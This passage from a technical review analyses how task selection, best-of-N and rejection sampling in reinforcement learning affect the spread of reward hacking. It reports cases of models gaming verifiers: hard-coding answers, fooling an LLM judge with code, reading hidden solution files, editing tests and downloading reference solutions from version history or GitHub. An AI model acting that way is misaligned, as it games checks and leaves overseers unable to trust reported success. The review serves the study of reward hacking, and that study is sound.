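where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This expression is largest at p = 0.5. It works as an approximation when β is large, but not as a general lower bound. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the formula gives 12.5, while the actual divergence is about 4.3. At that β, the divergence is largest for tasks with an acceptance rate near 10 percent, so the case for half-solved tasks depends on the penalty. In either case, the "best" policy is the one that earns the most proxy reward, which may be one that uses the exploit.

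Even so, a filter of this kind should hold back a new exploit on unsolvable tasks. If only one of 16 rollouts uses the exploit, the acceptance rate is 6 percent, so the 25–75 percent filter drops the group. The exploit would have had its largest advantage, 3.87, in that group. The filter keeps such groups only after the exploit has become common, for instance by spreading from tasks that the policy sometimes solves. On those tasks, honest answers also earn reward, so the exploit gets a smaller advantage. This fits the planted-exploit experiments, in which empty answers spread only on hard prompts and a rewarded keyword spread most slowly at moderate difficulty.

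*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) ranks tasks by p(1 − p), which it calls *learnability*, instead of using fixed limits. It trains agents on maze and robot-navigation levels. By default, the method tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of each training batch from them. An unsolvable level with a new exploit that works 5 percent of the time would have a learnability of about 0.05, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so the method would store it only if fewer than 1,000 of the 5,000 levels scored higher.

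### Preferring tasks with fast progress

A task's acceptance rate can also matter because of how quickly it is changing. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *From Data-Centric to Sample-Centric*, multiply every advantage on a task by a weight

w = σ(8Δ) + 0.5

Here Δ is the change in the task's smoothed acceptance rate since the previous pass through the data, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A task whose rate hasn't changed has a weight of 1. If its smoothed rate rises from 5 to 35 percent, the weight is 1.42, whether the rise came from better reasoning or from an exploit. When the exploit's success rate levels off, the weight returns to 1. At 100 percent, the method leaves the task out of the next pass.

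The weight always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so it varies less than the advantage. But it would favor behavior that spreads suddenly, such as an exploit that works on nearly any problem and can raise the acceptance rates of many tasks at once. Honest skill often improves more gradually. The rule could also slow recovery after engineers fix the verifier. If a task's smoothed acceptance rate falls by 30 points after the fix, its weight drops to 0.58, which weakens the updates that would discourage the exploit.

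Chen and colleagues combine this weighting with hints. When every rollout on a problem fails, the policy tries again with the first 30 to 80 percent of an expert solution in its prompt. Hints can lead to honest answers on problems where only an exploit would otherwise pass. However, a single accepted exploit among the first rollouts raises the acceptance rate above zero, so the policy gets no hint.

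### Preferring tasks with high regret

*Regret* is the gap between the best possible return on a task and the return the current policy gets. Methods that select for high regret are meant to find tasks on which the policy could do much better, while avoiding impossible ones, where even the best policy earns nothing. Researchers developed these methods mostly for game levels. They can rarely compute the best possible return, so they estimate it.

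In *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel score each level by the average size of the advantages in the agent's latest attempt. They reason that levels at the edge of the agent's ability score high because the outcome is hard to predict, while levels far beyond its ability score low because the agent expects to fail and does. On 16 video games with computer-generated levels, the method raised average test returns by 28 percent over uniform sampling. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) later connected the method to the theory of regret, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses a version of it.

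An exploit on an unsolvable level would raise the level's score the first time it worked. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent's value estimate equals its current success rate p throughout the attempt, and there is no discounting. A successful attempt then scores 1 − p, and a failed one scores p. If the exploit works 1 percent of the time, its first success gives the level a score of 0.99, close to the maximum. A learnability filter would give the same level almost no priority.

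In the setting Jiang and colleagues used for the video games, a level's score-based probability is proportional to 1/rank^10, so the top level gets 99.9 percent of the score-based draws. These draws make up 90 percent of all replays, and the rest favor levels the agent hasn't played for a long time. But the top level's boost may be short, because the next failed attempt would lower its score to 0.01.

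Another common estimate of regret, MaxMC, subtracts the agent's current value estimate from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. One lucky exploit is enough to set that maximum to 1. The estimated regret then stays near 1 until the agent has learned to use the exploit reliably, so the rule keeps selecting the level and the agent keeps practicing the exploit. If engineers fix the flaw before then but keep the old maximum, the level will seem to offer a large gain that no policy can achieve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can stall when selection keeps returning to levels whose regret can't fall any further, and an outdated maximum would create such a level artificially.

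Exploited levels may also keep being selected after the agent has mastered them. Rutherford and colleagues compared MaxMC scores with success rates on 2,500 robot-navigation levels. The scores had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success, so selecting by MaxMC often chose levels the agent could already solve. The researchers suspect that poor value estimates caused this.

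*PSPO* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to math prompts. It proposes three ways to set a prompt's priority from the absolute advantages in its GRPO group: the average, the maximum, or the value for the last rollout. If an exploit is the only accepted rollout in a group of 16, the average is 0.48 and the maximum is 3.87. In a half-solved group, both are 1. The exploit's prompt therefore ranks below a half-solved one under the average, but far above it under the maximum. The paper's main experiments used the last rollout, which gives the exploit's prompt a high priority only one time in 16. Adding prioritization to GRPO raised one model's average accuracy from 52.7 to 57.9 percent but lowered another's from 29.1 to 26.9 percent.

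### When selecting rare tasks prevents a shortcut

Regret-based selection can also reduce unwanted behavior. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in most training levels, so a mouse that always went to that corner would do almost as well as one that looked for the cheese. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent learns a substitute goal like this one and pursues it competently in new situations.

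The mouse learned to go to the corner under random sampling unless about 10 percent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere, but 1 percent was enough to prevent this under regret-based selection. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on the rare levels where the cheese isn't in the corner, so the method chooses those levels more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that a policy which nearly minimizes its worst-case regret can't misgeneralize in this way on any later mix of levels.

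The proof and the experiments assume that the reward is correct on the rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real reward functions may be wrong in those cases. Selecting rare, high-regret tasks gives the policy more evidence against a shortcut if the reward there is correct, but more practice at exploiting the reward if it is flawed. The selection also depends on how accurately regret is estimated. In a game with keys and chests, where the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, a biased estimate made one regret-based method do worse than random sampling.

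In some versions, Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this bias by using a maze-solving program to compute the best possible return for each maze. A solver for the intended task would also protect against exploits on unsolvable levels, because it would set the best honest return on those levels to zero. But such solvers rarely exist for the tasks people want language models to learn.

### Hacking rises with difficulty at test time

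A curriculum that favors hard tasks could also increase hacking simply because models hack more often when a task is hard. Roth, Samanta and colleagues tested this with text-based games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). They gave each model access to a simulated file system containing a hidden file with the solution and the game's source code, which had a planted bug. A program recorded whether the model read the solution or used the bug, so the results didn't depend on another model's judgment.

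Roth and colleagues tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and the 15-puzzle by shuffling the tiles more. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Each combination had only 10 runs, so the standard error of a single hack rate could be up to 16 percentage points, but the trend appeared across many combinations.

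Some of the increase may come from mistakes. The planted bug in the Tower of Hanoi let a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, and a model that loses track of a long solution might do this by accident. Roth and colleagues note that weaker models may trigger a bug by accident and that a model may open a file out of curiosity. But they also found models that acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hack rate but did not eliminate it.

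These experiments suggest that models produce exploits more often on hard tasks. A curriculum that moved to harder tasks could therefore make exploits more common in the training samples even before it changed the policy. But the experiments tested finished models and involved no training, so they don't show that selecting hard tasks makes hacking spread.

### Pre-PPO and the opposite result

In contrast, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, chose challenging prompts to reduce reward hacking. The ByteDance team had added five million new prompts to an original set of one million, on subjects such as math, coding and creative writing. The extra data brought no improvement. Test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

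Their reward system had three parts:

- A conventional reward model learned from human choices between pairs of answers.
- A generative reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct solution. For other tasks, it was the best of several answers from an earlier version of the model, as chosen by the conventional reward model.
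- Task-specific verifiers checked answers directly, for example by running code.

The generative model scored answers from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that an answer was as good as the reference. About 90 percent of the new prompts scored above 0.5, although the references were supposed to be very good. Shen and colleagues inspected the high-scoring answers by hand and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

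Shen and colleagues devised a selection method, Pre-PPO, which adjusts scores within each subject so that subjects with generally low scores don't dominate. It then keeps the lowest-scoring 10 percent of the new prompts. They added these to the original million prompts and trained again. They selected the prompts with a model of about 25 billion parameters and reused the selection for a model of about 150 billion.

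On the harder of two test sets, Pre-PPO alone raised the larger model's overall score from 34.0 to 35.1. Combining it with training on math and coding first raised the score to 35.4. Human evaluators gave the combined method 67.6, compared with 64.4 for the baseline. In the smaller model, Pre-PPO matched the baseline until step 2,000 and then kept improving until step 4,000, while the baseline leveled off. Keeping 20 or 50 percent of the new prompts instead of 10 percent worsened performance.

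Shen and colleagues conclude that the selected prompts are less prone to hacking. This is plausible, but they infer it from test scores and do not report how often the models hacked after selection. The selection also changed the data in other ways, such as removing creative-task prompts whose answers differed greatly from one another. They suspect that learning such coarse differences early in training harms later progress.

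The findings on hard tasks from Pre-PPO and the experiments with weak verifiers seem to conflict, but a low score can have different causes. Four hypothetical tasks illustrate this.

| Task | Correct answers | Accepted exploits | Acceptance rate | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier, easy problem | 75% | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| Weak verifier, hard problem | 5% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Learned reward, easily fooled | 20% | 60% | 80% | 75% |
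| Learned reward, harder to fool | 20% | 5% | 25% | 20% |

In the first two rows, the exploit works equally well on both tasks, as hard-coding does when a few fixed tests decide the reward. The acceptance rates differ only because the honest success rates differ, so selecting low-scoring tasks raises the hacked share. In the last two rows, the policy is equally good at both tasks, but the reward model is easier to fool on one of them. Selecting low-scoring tasks then lowers the hacked share, because many of the high scores came from hacking.

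Pre-PPO also had strong reference answers to compare scores against, which a pass-or-fail verifier lacks. Scores far above those of the reference answers were suspicious, so the method was partly removing prompts on which the policy was already hacking. But it does this only once, so if the policy later finds an exploit on one of the remaining prompts, the selection rule won't remove that prompt.

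### Task order and sample weight

A curriculum can change when the policy trains on a task without changing how much the task counts over the whole run. Shen and colleagues emphasized math and coding mainly by changing the order of tasks. They started with coding prompts alone, gradually added math, and finally used the full mixture, because math and coding had the rewards that were hardest to hack. Test scores improved throughout training on tasks with direct verifiers, until about step 2,800 on tasks with a known correct answer for comparison, and until about step 2,100 on tasks without one.

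Postponing the easily hacked tasks would delay hacking on them even if the task order had no other benefit. A fair test would therefore count only the training steps on those tasks.

*Scheduling Your LLM Reinforcement Learning with Reasoning Trees* (2025) uses sample weights to set the order in which training emphasizes math problems. The method ranks the problems by how easily it estimates the policy could learn them, then gives them weights between a minimum and a maximum, such as 0.2 and 0.8. Under the published formula, the order of the weights reverses halfway through training, so the easiest problem goes from 0.8 to 0.2 and the hardest from 0.2 to 0.8. Both average 0.5, so the schedule changes when each is emphasized but not its total weight.

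Task order alone could still affect how strongly training reinforces an exploit. Suppose the verifier accepts an exploit 60 percent of the time. On a hard task where it accepts 10 percent of all rollouts, the exploit's expected advantage is 1.67. If the policy first learns enough from easier tasks to raise the overall acceptance rate on the hard task to 50 percent with honest answers, the expected advantage is only 0.2. Training on easier tasks first could therefore weaken an exploit that replaces honest answers. It would have less effect on an exploit that is added to honest answers, such as self-praise, and might even strengthen that exploit if the policy learns the habit on easy tasks and carries it over to hard ones.

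Drawing a task more often, unlike giving its rollouts more weight, gives the policy more chances to discover an exploit. If an algorithm draws a task four times as often and divides each update by four, the average update stays the same, but the policy makes four times as many attempts, so a rare exploit is likely to appear sooner. The importance weights that Zhu and colleagues use to correct for frequent draws can therefore limit how strongly training reinforces an exploit, but they don't remove the extra attempts.

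## Keeping only the highest-scoring outputs

Engineers can also wait until the policy has finished its attempts and keep only the highest-scoring outputs. *Best-of-N selection* returns the highest-scoring of N answers at inference time, without changing the weights. *Rejection sampling* trains the policy to imitate the outputs that were kept, and *expert iteration* repeats the sampling, selection and training with the updated policy.

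Suppose a policy can't solve a problem, but 1 percent of its outputs are exploits that the verifier accepts. If users receive only the highest-scoring of 100 outputs, they get an exploit 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^100), even though the policy has not changed.

Even so, a pass-or-fail verifier can't make best-of-N selection less accurate as N grows, provided that it accepts every correct answer. Let q be the acceptance rate on a prompt and s the hacked share of accepted answers. If the system picks at random among the answers that pass, it returns a correct one with probability

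(1 − s) × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

With a pass/fail scorer, the share of returned answers that are correct rises toward 1 − s as N grows and never falls, where s is the share of accepted outputs that are exploits. If 5 percent of outputs are correct and 5 percent are accepted exploits, going from N = 1 to N = 100 raises each group's share of the returned answers from 5 to nearly 50 percent. The drawback is that false successes replace visible failures. Accuracy can rise and then fall only if the scorer rates some wrong answers above correct ones, which requires graded scores.

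### Why the top score overstates quality

Learned reward models give graded scores. In the simplest description, an answer's score S is its true quality R plus an error ε, where R and ε are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. The expected error of an answer with score s then follows from a standard property of Gaussian variables. The expected value of one, given another, is a straight line through the means, and its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known variable. Because the error is independent of quality, its covariance with the score is just its own variance. Therefore

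E[ε | S = s] = s × Var(ε) / (Var(R) + Var(ε))

The expected error is the score multiplied by the error's share of the total variance. If quality and error both have variance 1, on average half of any high score is error.

The highest of 100 standard Gaussian values averages 2.51. The score has a variance of 2, so the top score among 100 answers averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. On average, half of that is error, which leaves a true quality of about 1.8. A single random answer has an average quality of zero, so selection still helps.

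| N | Average top score | Average true quality of the winner | Average true quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The gap between score and quality widens with N, but quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues used the same model to point out that true reward would always rise along with the proxy if independent Gaussian error were the reward model's only flaw. Wahi notes that a constant error does even less damage, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

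### What makes quality fall

Quality can fall as N grows if very large scoring errors are too common. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyzed how the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution when true quality has a fixed range. Suppose two answers with qualities 1 and 0 both receive a score of 10. The better answer needed an error of 9 and the worse one an error of 10. The rarer an error of 10 is compared with an error of 9, the more strongly the score favors the better answer.

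| Error distribution | Odds favoring the better answer at a score of 10 | Odds at a score of 100 | Quality of the winner as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (standard deviation 1) | About 13,000 to 1 | About 10^43 to 1 | Rises toward the maximum |
| Laplace (scale 1) | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | Levels off |
| Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) | 1.5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | Eventually returns to the average of all answers |

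The last distribution is *heavy-tailed*, which means that huge errors are rare but not much rarer than large ones. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality. Selection works at moderate N, when the top scores still reflect quality, and stops working when N is large enough for the samples to include extreme errors.

In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found that, as the number of candidates grew, quality rose and then fell for t-distributions with up to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts an eventual fall. So finding no harm with one number of candidates doesn't guarantee safety with a larger number.

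Quality can also fall when scores vary more among bad answers than among good ones. In that case even Gaussian error is enough. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let correct answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and let wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. If μ_c is higher but σ_w is larger, accuracy improves at first and then declines toward zero. The two top scores meet at roughly

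N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

With means of 1 and 0, σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.5, N* is about 7. Reducing σ_w to 1.25 raises N* to about 3,000, so a small difference in spread can determine whether the problem appears in practice. The formula gives only a rough estimate because it relies on an approximation for very large samples. In the first example, if half the answers are correct, the average top scores meet near N = 55 rather than 7.

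Exploits fit this second pattern. A hard-coded function is nearly worthless but can score as high as a working program, so wrong answers include both obvious failures with low scores and exploits with very high ones. Gui and colleagues simulated errors that were largest for the worst answers, and in some cases choosing the highest-scoring answer did worse than choosing at random. In one of these cases, the scorer still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly. At N = 64, half the winners come from roughly the top 1 percent of scores, so a scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the answers that selection returns.

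These failures were uncommon with real reward models. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each problem in two math datasets and ranked them with four reward models. When the models were given both the question and the answer, accuracy never fell by a statistically significant amount. When they were given only the answers, one model's accuracy on one dataset peaked when it chose from 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it chose from 256. In a separate set of 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers per prompt, the few failures were all in code generation.

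Heavy-tailed error can also cause reward hacking during training. Engineers often add a *KL penalty*, which reduces the policy's reward as it moves away from its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes policies that earn very high proxy reward under heavy-tailed error while staying close to the starting policy, so the penalty hardly affects them. Whether training produces such a policy depends on the training dynamics, and a bounded reward, such as 0 or 1, prevents the problem.

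### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022, both for selection at use time and for training. The large model that served as the true reward had 6 billion parameters and labeled pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a policy against each proxy. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true score then followed two simple curves:

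Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β the harm from overoptimization, and each method has its own fitted values. Larger proxy models had a lower β. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but overoptimized by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

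They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The curves imply that overoptimization develops much more slowly at use time than in training. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. Best-of-n has a divergence of only

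ln n − (n − 1)/n

so if quality peaked at n = 1,000, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion samples. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would therefore lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. Both figures assume that the fitted curves continue to hold well past the peak.

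A better reward model delays the fall in true reward, but with quickly diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived that the largest achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Squaring M would raise the gain by only about 40 percent. They tested this using best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward. With the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so that experiment can't distinguish the two, though it does rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root.

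### Softer selection

If the highest score is the one most likely to be inflated, a system can avoid always choosing it. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues studied as a protection against reward hacking at use time, picks candidate i with probability

e^(λr_i) / Σ_j e^(λr_j)

where r_i is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With two candidates that score 2 and 3, the better-scoring one wins 73 percent of the time at λ = 1 and 99.3 percent at λ = 5.

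In one test, Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy that was correct for 95 percent of 60,000 responses, but for the top 5 percent, higher scores meant lower quality. With the best value of λ, soft selection achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates. In a second test, they trained small proxy models on preference labels. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Some proxies led to overoptimization, and a well-chosen λ prevented the decline in true reward. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. Finding the best λ requires true scores for a sample of answers, from human raters or a more expensive model.

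Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. This doesn't hold in every case. If true reward is high in the top 10 percent of scores, low in the top 1 percent and high again in the top 0.01 percent, best-of-n will improve, get worse and improve again. Gui and colleagues prove the narrower result that true reward can't change direction more often as n grows than its average does across rising score ranks. An engineer who sees true reward drop once therefore can't be sure it will keep dropping, although a single peak is the simplest case.

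### Robot arms and software agents

Two studies from November 2026 tested selection during multi-step tasks and seem to disagree about its risks. Neither changed the weights of the model it tested.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate simulator.

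For some tasks, a larger N was clearly harmful. When the robot had to place a frying pan and the predicted positions were noisy, raising N from 5 to 75 candidates increased the average predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196 but lowered the accurate reward from 0.004 to −0.001. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, when the arm responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion fell from 82 percent at N = 30 to 70 percent at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples because they showed strong effects.

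Across all 60 test cases, selection with a faulty simulator still helped.

| | No selection | N = 75, faulty simulator | N = 75, accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The simulator's errors eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completion and four fifths of the possible reduction in violations. The safety loss was greater partly because a larger pool of candidates contains more dangerous movements that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe. Khattar and colleagues tested this on saved decisions affected by noise, allowing only movements predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that still led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

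At its best setting, softer selection modestly raised safe completion, from 48.7 to 53.0 percent when the simulated arm responded too weakly, from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when it responded too strongly, and from 44.5 to 45.8 percent with noisy positions. A winner's curse probably inflates these gains somewhat too, because the researchers tried four settings on the same cases and the best one differed across the three errors. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

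In contrast, *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found no rise in reward hacking among software agents. At every turn, one language model proposed 4 or 8 actions, and a second model chose the one most likely to make genuine progress. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, selecting from 8 candidates raised the weaker agent's pass rate from 47.5 to 55.2 percent. The stronger agent's pass rate rose from 73.3 to 76.7 percent.

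They then had another model inspect all 2,300 passing attempts for cheating, such as editing the tests or downloading the solution. It flagged 17. The rate was 0.9 percent without selection (4 of 430) and 0.7 percent with it (13 of 1,870). Because there were only four cases without selection, these figures can't rule out that selection doubled the rate. The inspecting model also came from the same family as one of the two selectors, so it might overlook the same shortcuts as that selector.

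The results probably differ mainly because the selecting scores differed in quality. In the robot study, the score contained deliberate errors, and the comparison with the accurate simulator shows that these errors caused much of the lost benefit. In the software study, the selectors were much more capable than the two agents proposing the actions. Each selector could solve more than 80 percent of the tasks, while the agents could solve 47 and 73 percent.

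The selectors also did not choose actions by the score that decided whether an attempt passed. The tests ran only at the end, so selection could favor a shortcut only if the selector mistook it for progress. This happened once, on an ambiguous task. The selector reasoned that the benchmark's source code probably defined the expected answer, and over several turns it chose actions that downloaded the code and read the reference solution.

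Two further differences make the studies hard to compare. One study chose from eight candidates and the other from 75, and choosing from eight is a far less thorough search for errors. The robot study also counted any choice with an inflated score as evidence of hacking, even when the cause was an ordinary prediction error, whereas the software study counted only cheating in attempts that passed.

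### Training on the winners

Training on selected outputs can compound a scorer's error. Suppose 1 percent of a policy's answers are exploits that outscore all its other answers. Engineers generate eight answers per prompt, keep the best one, and train the policy until its answers have the same distribution as the winners. If they repeat this, exploits make up 7.7 percent of the winners in the first round, 47 percent in the second and more than 99 percent in the third. Three rounds have the same effect as choosing the best of 512 answers from the original policy at inference time.

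A pass-or-fail verifier makes this less severe. If it accepts every correct answer and every exploit, a policy that perfectly imitates the accepted answers will keep the same ratio of exploits to correct answers on each prompt. If it accepts every correct answer but only half of the exploits, the ratio halves with each round. But on a prompt that the policy can't solve honestly, every accepted answer is an exploit, so the policy learns only exploits there.

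The rule for keeping winners also determines how much a rare exploit counts. In the earlier example of 100 accepted rollouts, five exploits are among ten lone successes, and the other 90 rollouts come from groups with five successes each. Keeping every accepted rollout makes exploits 5 percent of the training data, while GRPO would give them 14 percent of the positive update weight. Keeping only one winner per prompt leaves the ten lone successes but cuts the other 90 to 18, so exploits make up 5 of 28 examples, or 18 percent. Engineers who keep one answer per prompt for balance therefore favor rare successes slightly more than GRPO does.

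*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) tested a rejection-sampling method called RAFT. In each round, the model writes four answers to each of 1,024 math problems, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on all the rest. RAFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 23.6 to 52.3 percent, compared with 56.3 percent under GRPO. A version of RAFT that limits large changes in probability reached 56.1 percent.

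RAFT-style training improved faster than GRPO over roughly the first 100 to 200 rounds, and then GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues link this reversal to a rapid fall in the entropy of the RAFT-trained policy. Training only on successes quickly concentrates the policy on a few kinds of answer, which leaves it less able to find better ones. If one of those early successes were an exploit, the same concentration could entrench it, but Xiong and colleagues measured only accuracy, not hacking.

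### When the highest-advantage responses are the worst

Selecting by advantage assumes that a high advantage is a sign of quality. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found a training setup in which the opposite was true. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own responses, and a teacher model scores each token by how likely it would have been to write it. A token's advantage is

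log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

so training favors tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does.

Before training, the researchers sorted the student's responses into ten equal groups by average advantage. In a healthy setting, where the teacher was the student's starting model further trained with reinforcement learning, responses with higher advantages were shorter and more often correct. The student's accuracy on competition math problems rose from 20.9 percent before training to 37.1 percent after.

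In the other setting, a 4-billion-parameter general-purpose model taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had received no fine-tuning. The 10% of responses with the highest advantages were almost never correct and tended to be very long and repetitive, so keeping only those would have given the student almost nothing but bad examples. They may have scored highly because repetition is easy to predict once it has begun, even though the teacher rarely generated such text.

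Ordinary training on all the responses, weighted by advantage, was enough to amplify the problem.

| Collapsed setting | Accuracy | Responses that hit the length limit | Severely repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student's accuracy still rose by about 5 points. Cui and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking because the student followed the teacher's preferences more and more closely while its writing deteriorated. To test whether the collapse depended on which responses the teacher supervised, they kept the teacher, the problems and the training method the same but, when updating the student, ignored (*masked*) every response that reached the length limit.

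With masking, the student began to develop the same habits but then recovered. Masking raised its average accuracy on four sets of competition problems by 3.08 points, from 10.16 percent without masking to 13.24 percent, even though only about 10 percent of the responses still contributed to the updates. With two larger teachers, masking added 0.51 and 2.58 points. Three of the four sets contain only 30 problems each, with four answers per problem, so the 0.51-point gain could easily be chance.

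Fine-tuning the student on good examples before distillation prevented the collapse. That student rarely wrote long, repetitive responses at the start of distillation, so the teacher's bias had little to amplify. It finished with 16.38 percent accuracy, although part of its lead came from starting as a stronger model.

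## What recorded cases of reward hacking show about selection

Engineers have also described exploits that appeared in ordinary training runs without anyone planting them. They rarely say how the run selected its samples, but their accounts show what kinds of exploit arise and how people notice them.

### The boat race

OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race, is the best-known early case. The researchers had assumed that the game's points would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored higher than it could have by completing the course normally. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used, how quickly the agent learned to circle, or how the agent selected experience to train on.

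The points for hitting targets were a *shaping reward*, an extra reward meant to guide an agent toward its goal. As DeepMind (2020) explains, this one changed the optimal policy to going in circles. A *potential-based* shaping reward avoids the problem. It gives each position s a value Φ(s) and, leaving out discounting, pays

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. Around any loop these payments add up to zero, because the agent ends where it began. The boat's targets kept reappearing, so every lap paid again. An algorithm that maximized the points well enough would therefore end up circling under any sampling rule. Prioritization could have changed only how soon it got there.

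### A judge confused by code

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) describes an exploit that appeared in reinforcement learning experiments at Meta. Gaia2 is a set of tasks in a simulated smartphone with apps for email, calendars and contacts. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference solution. It checks details such as ID numbers exactly and uses a language model to judge free text.

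The agent learned to fool this judge on search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. It put increasingly complex code into its answers until the judge accepted wrong ones. Adding a check on the style of the text stopped the exploit.

Search tasks were easy to exploit because they require only one such action, the final answer, so a single mistaken judgment could earn the reward. If the judge wrongly accepts half of these confusing texts and its mistakes are independent, the exploit earns the reward 50 percent of the time on a task with one text, but only 12.5 percent of the time on a task with three. A curriculum that favored search tasks would have led to more rewards for this exploit.

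The verifier looks very accurate on ordinary data. In a test on 450 human-labeled attempts, 99 percent of those it accepted were correct, compared with 53 percent of those accepted by a language-model judge alone. But as with the judges of math answers, such accuracy is a poor guide to whether a policy will learn to exploit the verifier.

### Agents that fetched the correct code

In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python projects. The tasks came from SWE-smith, a dataset made by inserting bugs into real open-source projects, so the correct code already existed elsewhere. The model learned to search the project's version history for it. It also downloaded the code from GitHub or through Python's package installer and networking tools.

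The researchers found these exploits by having other AI agents read the recorded rollouts. They then hid the version history and blocked all network connections except those to approved services. They trained with GRPO, but don't report how many rollouts contained hacks or how quickly the hacks spread.

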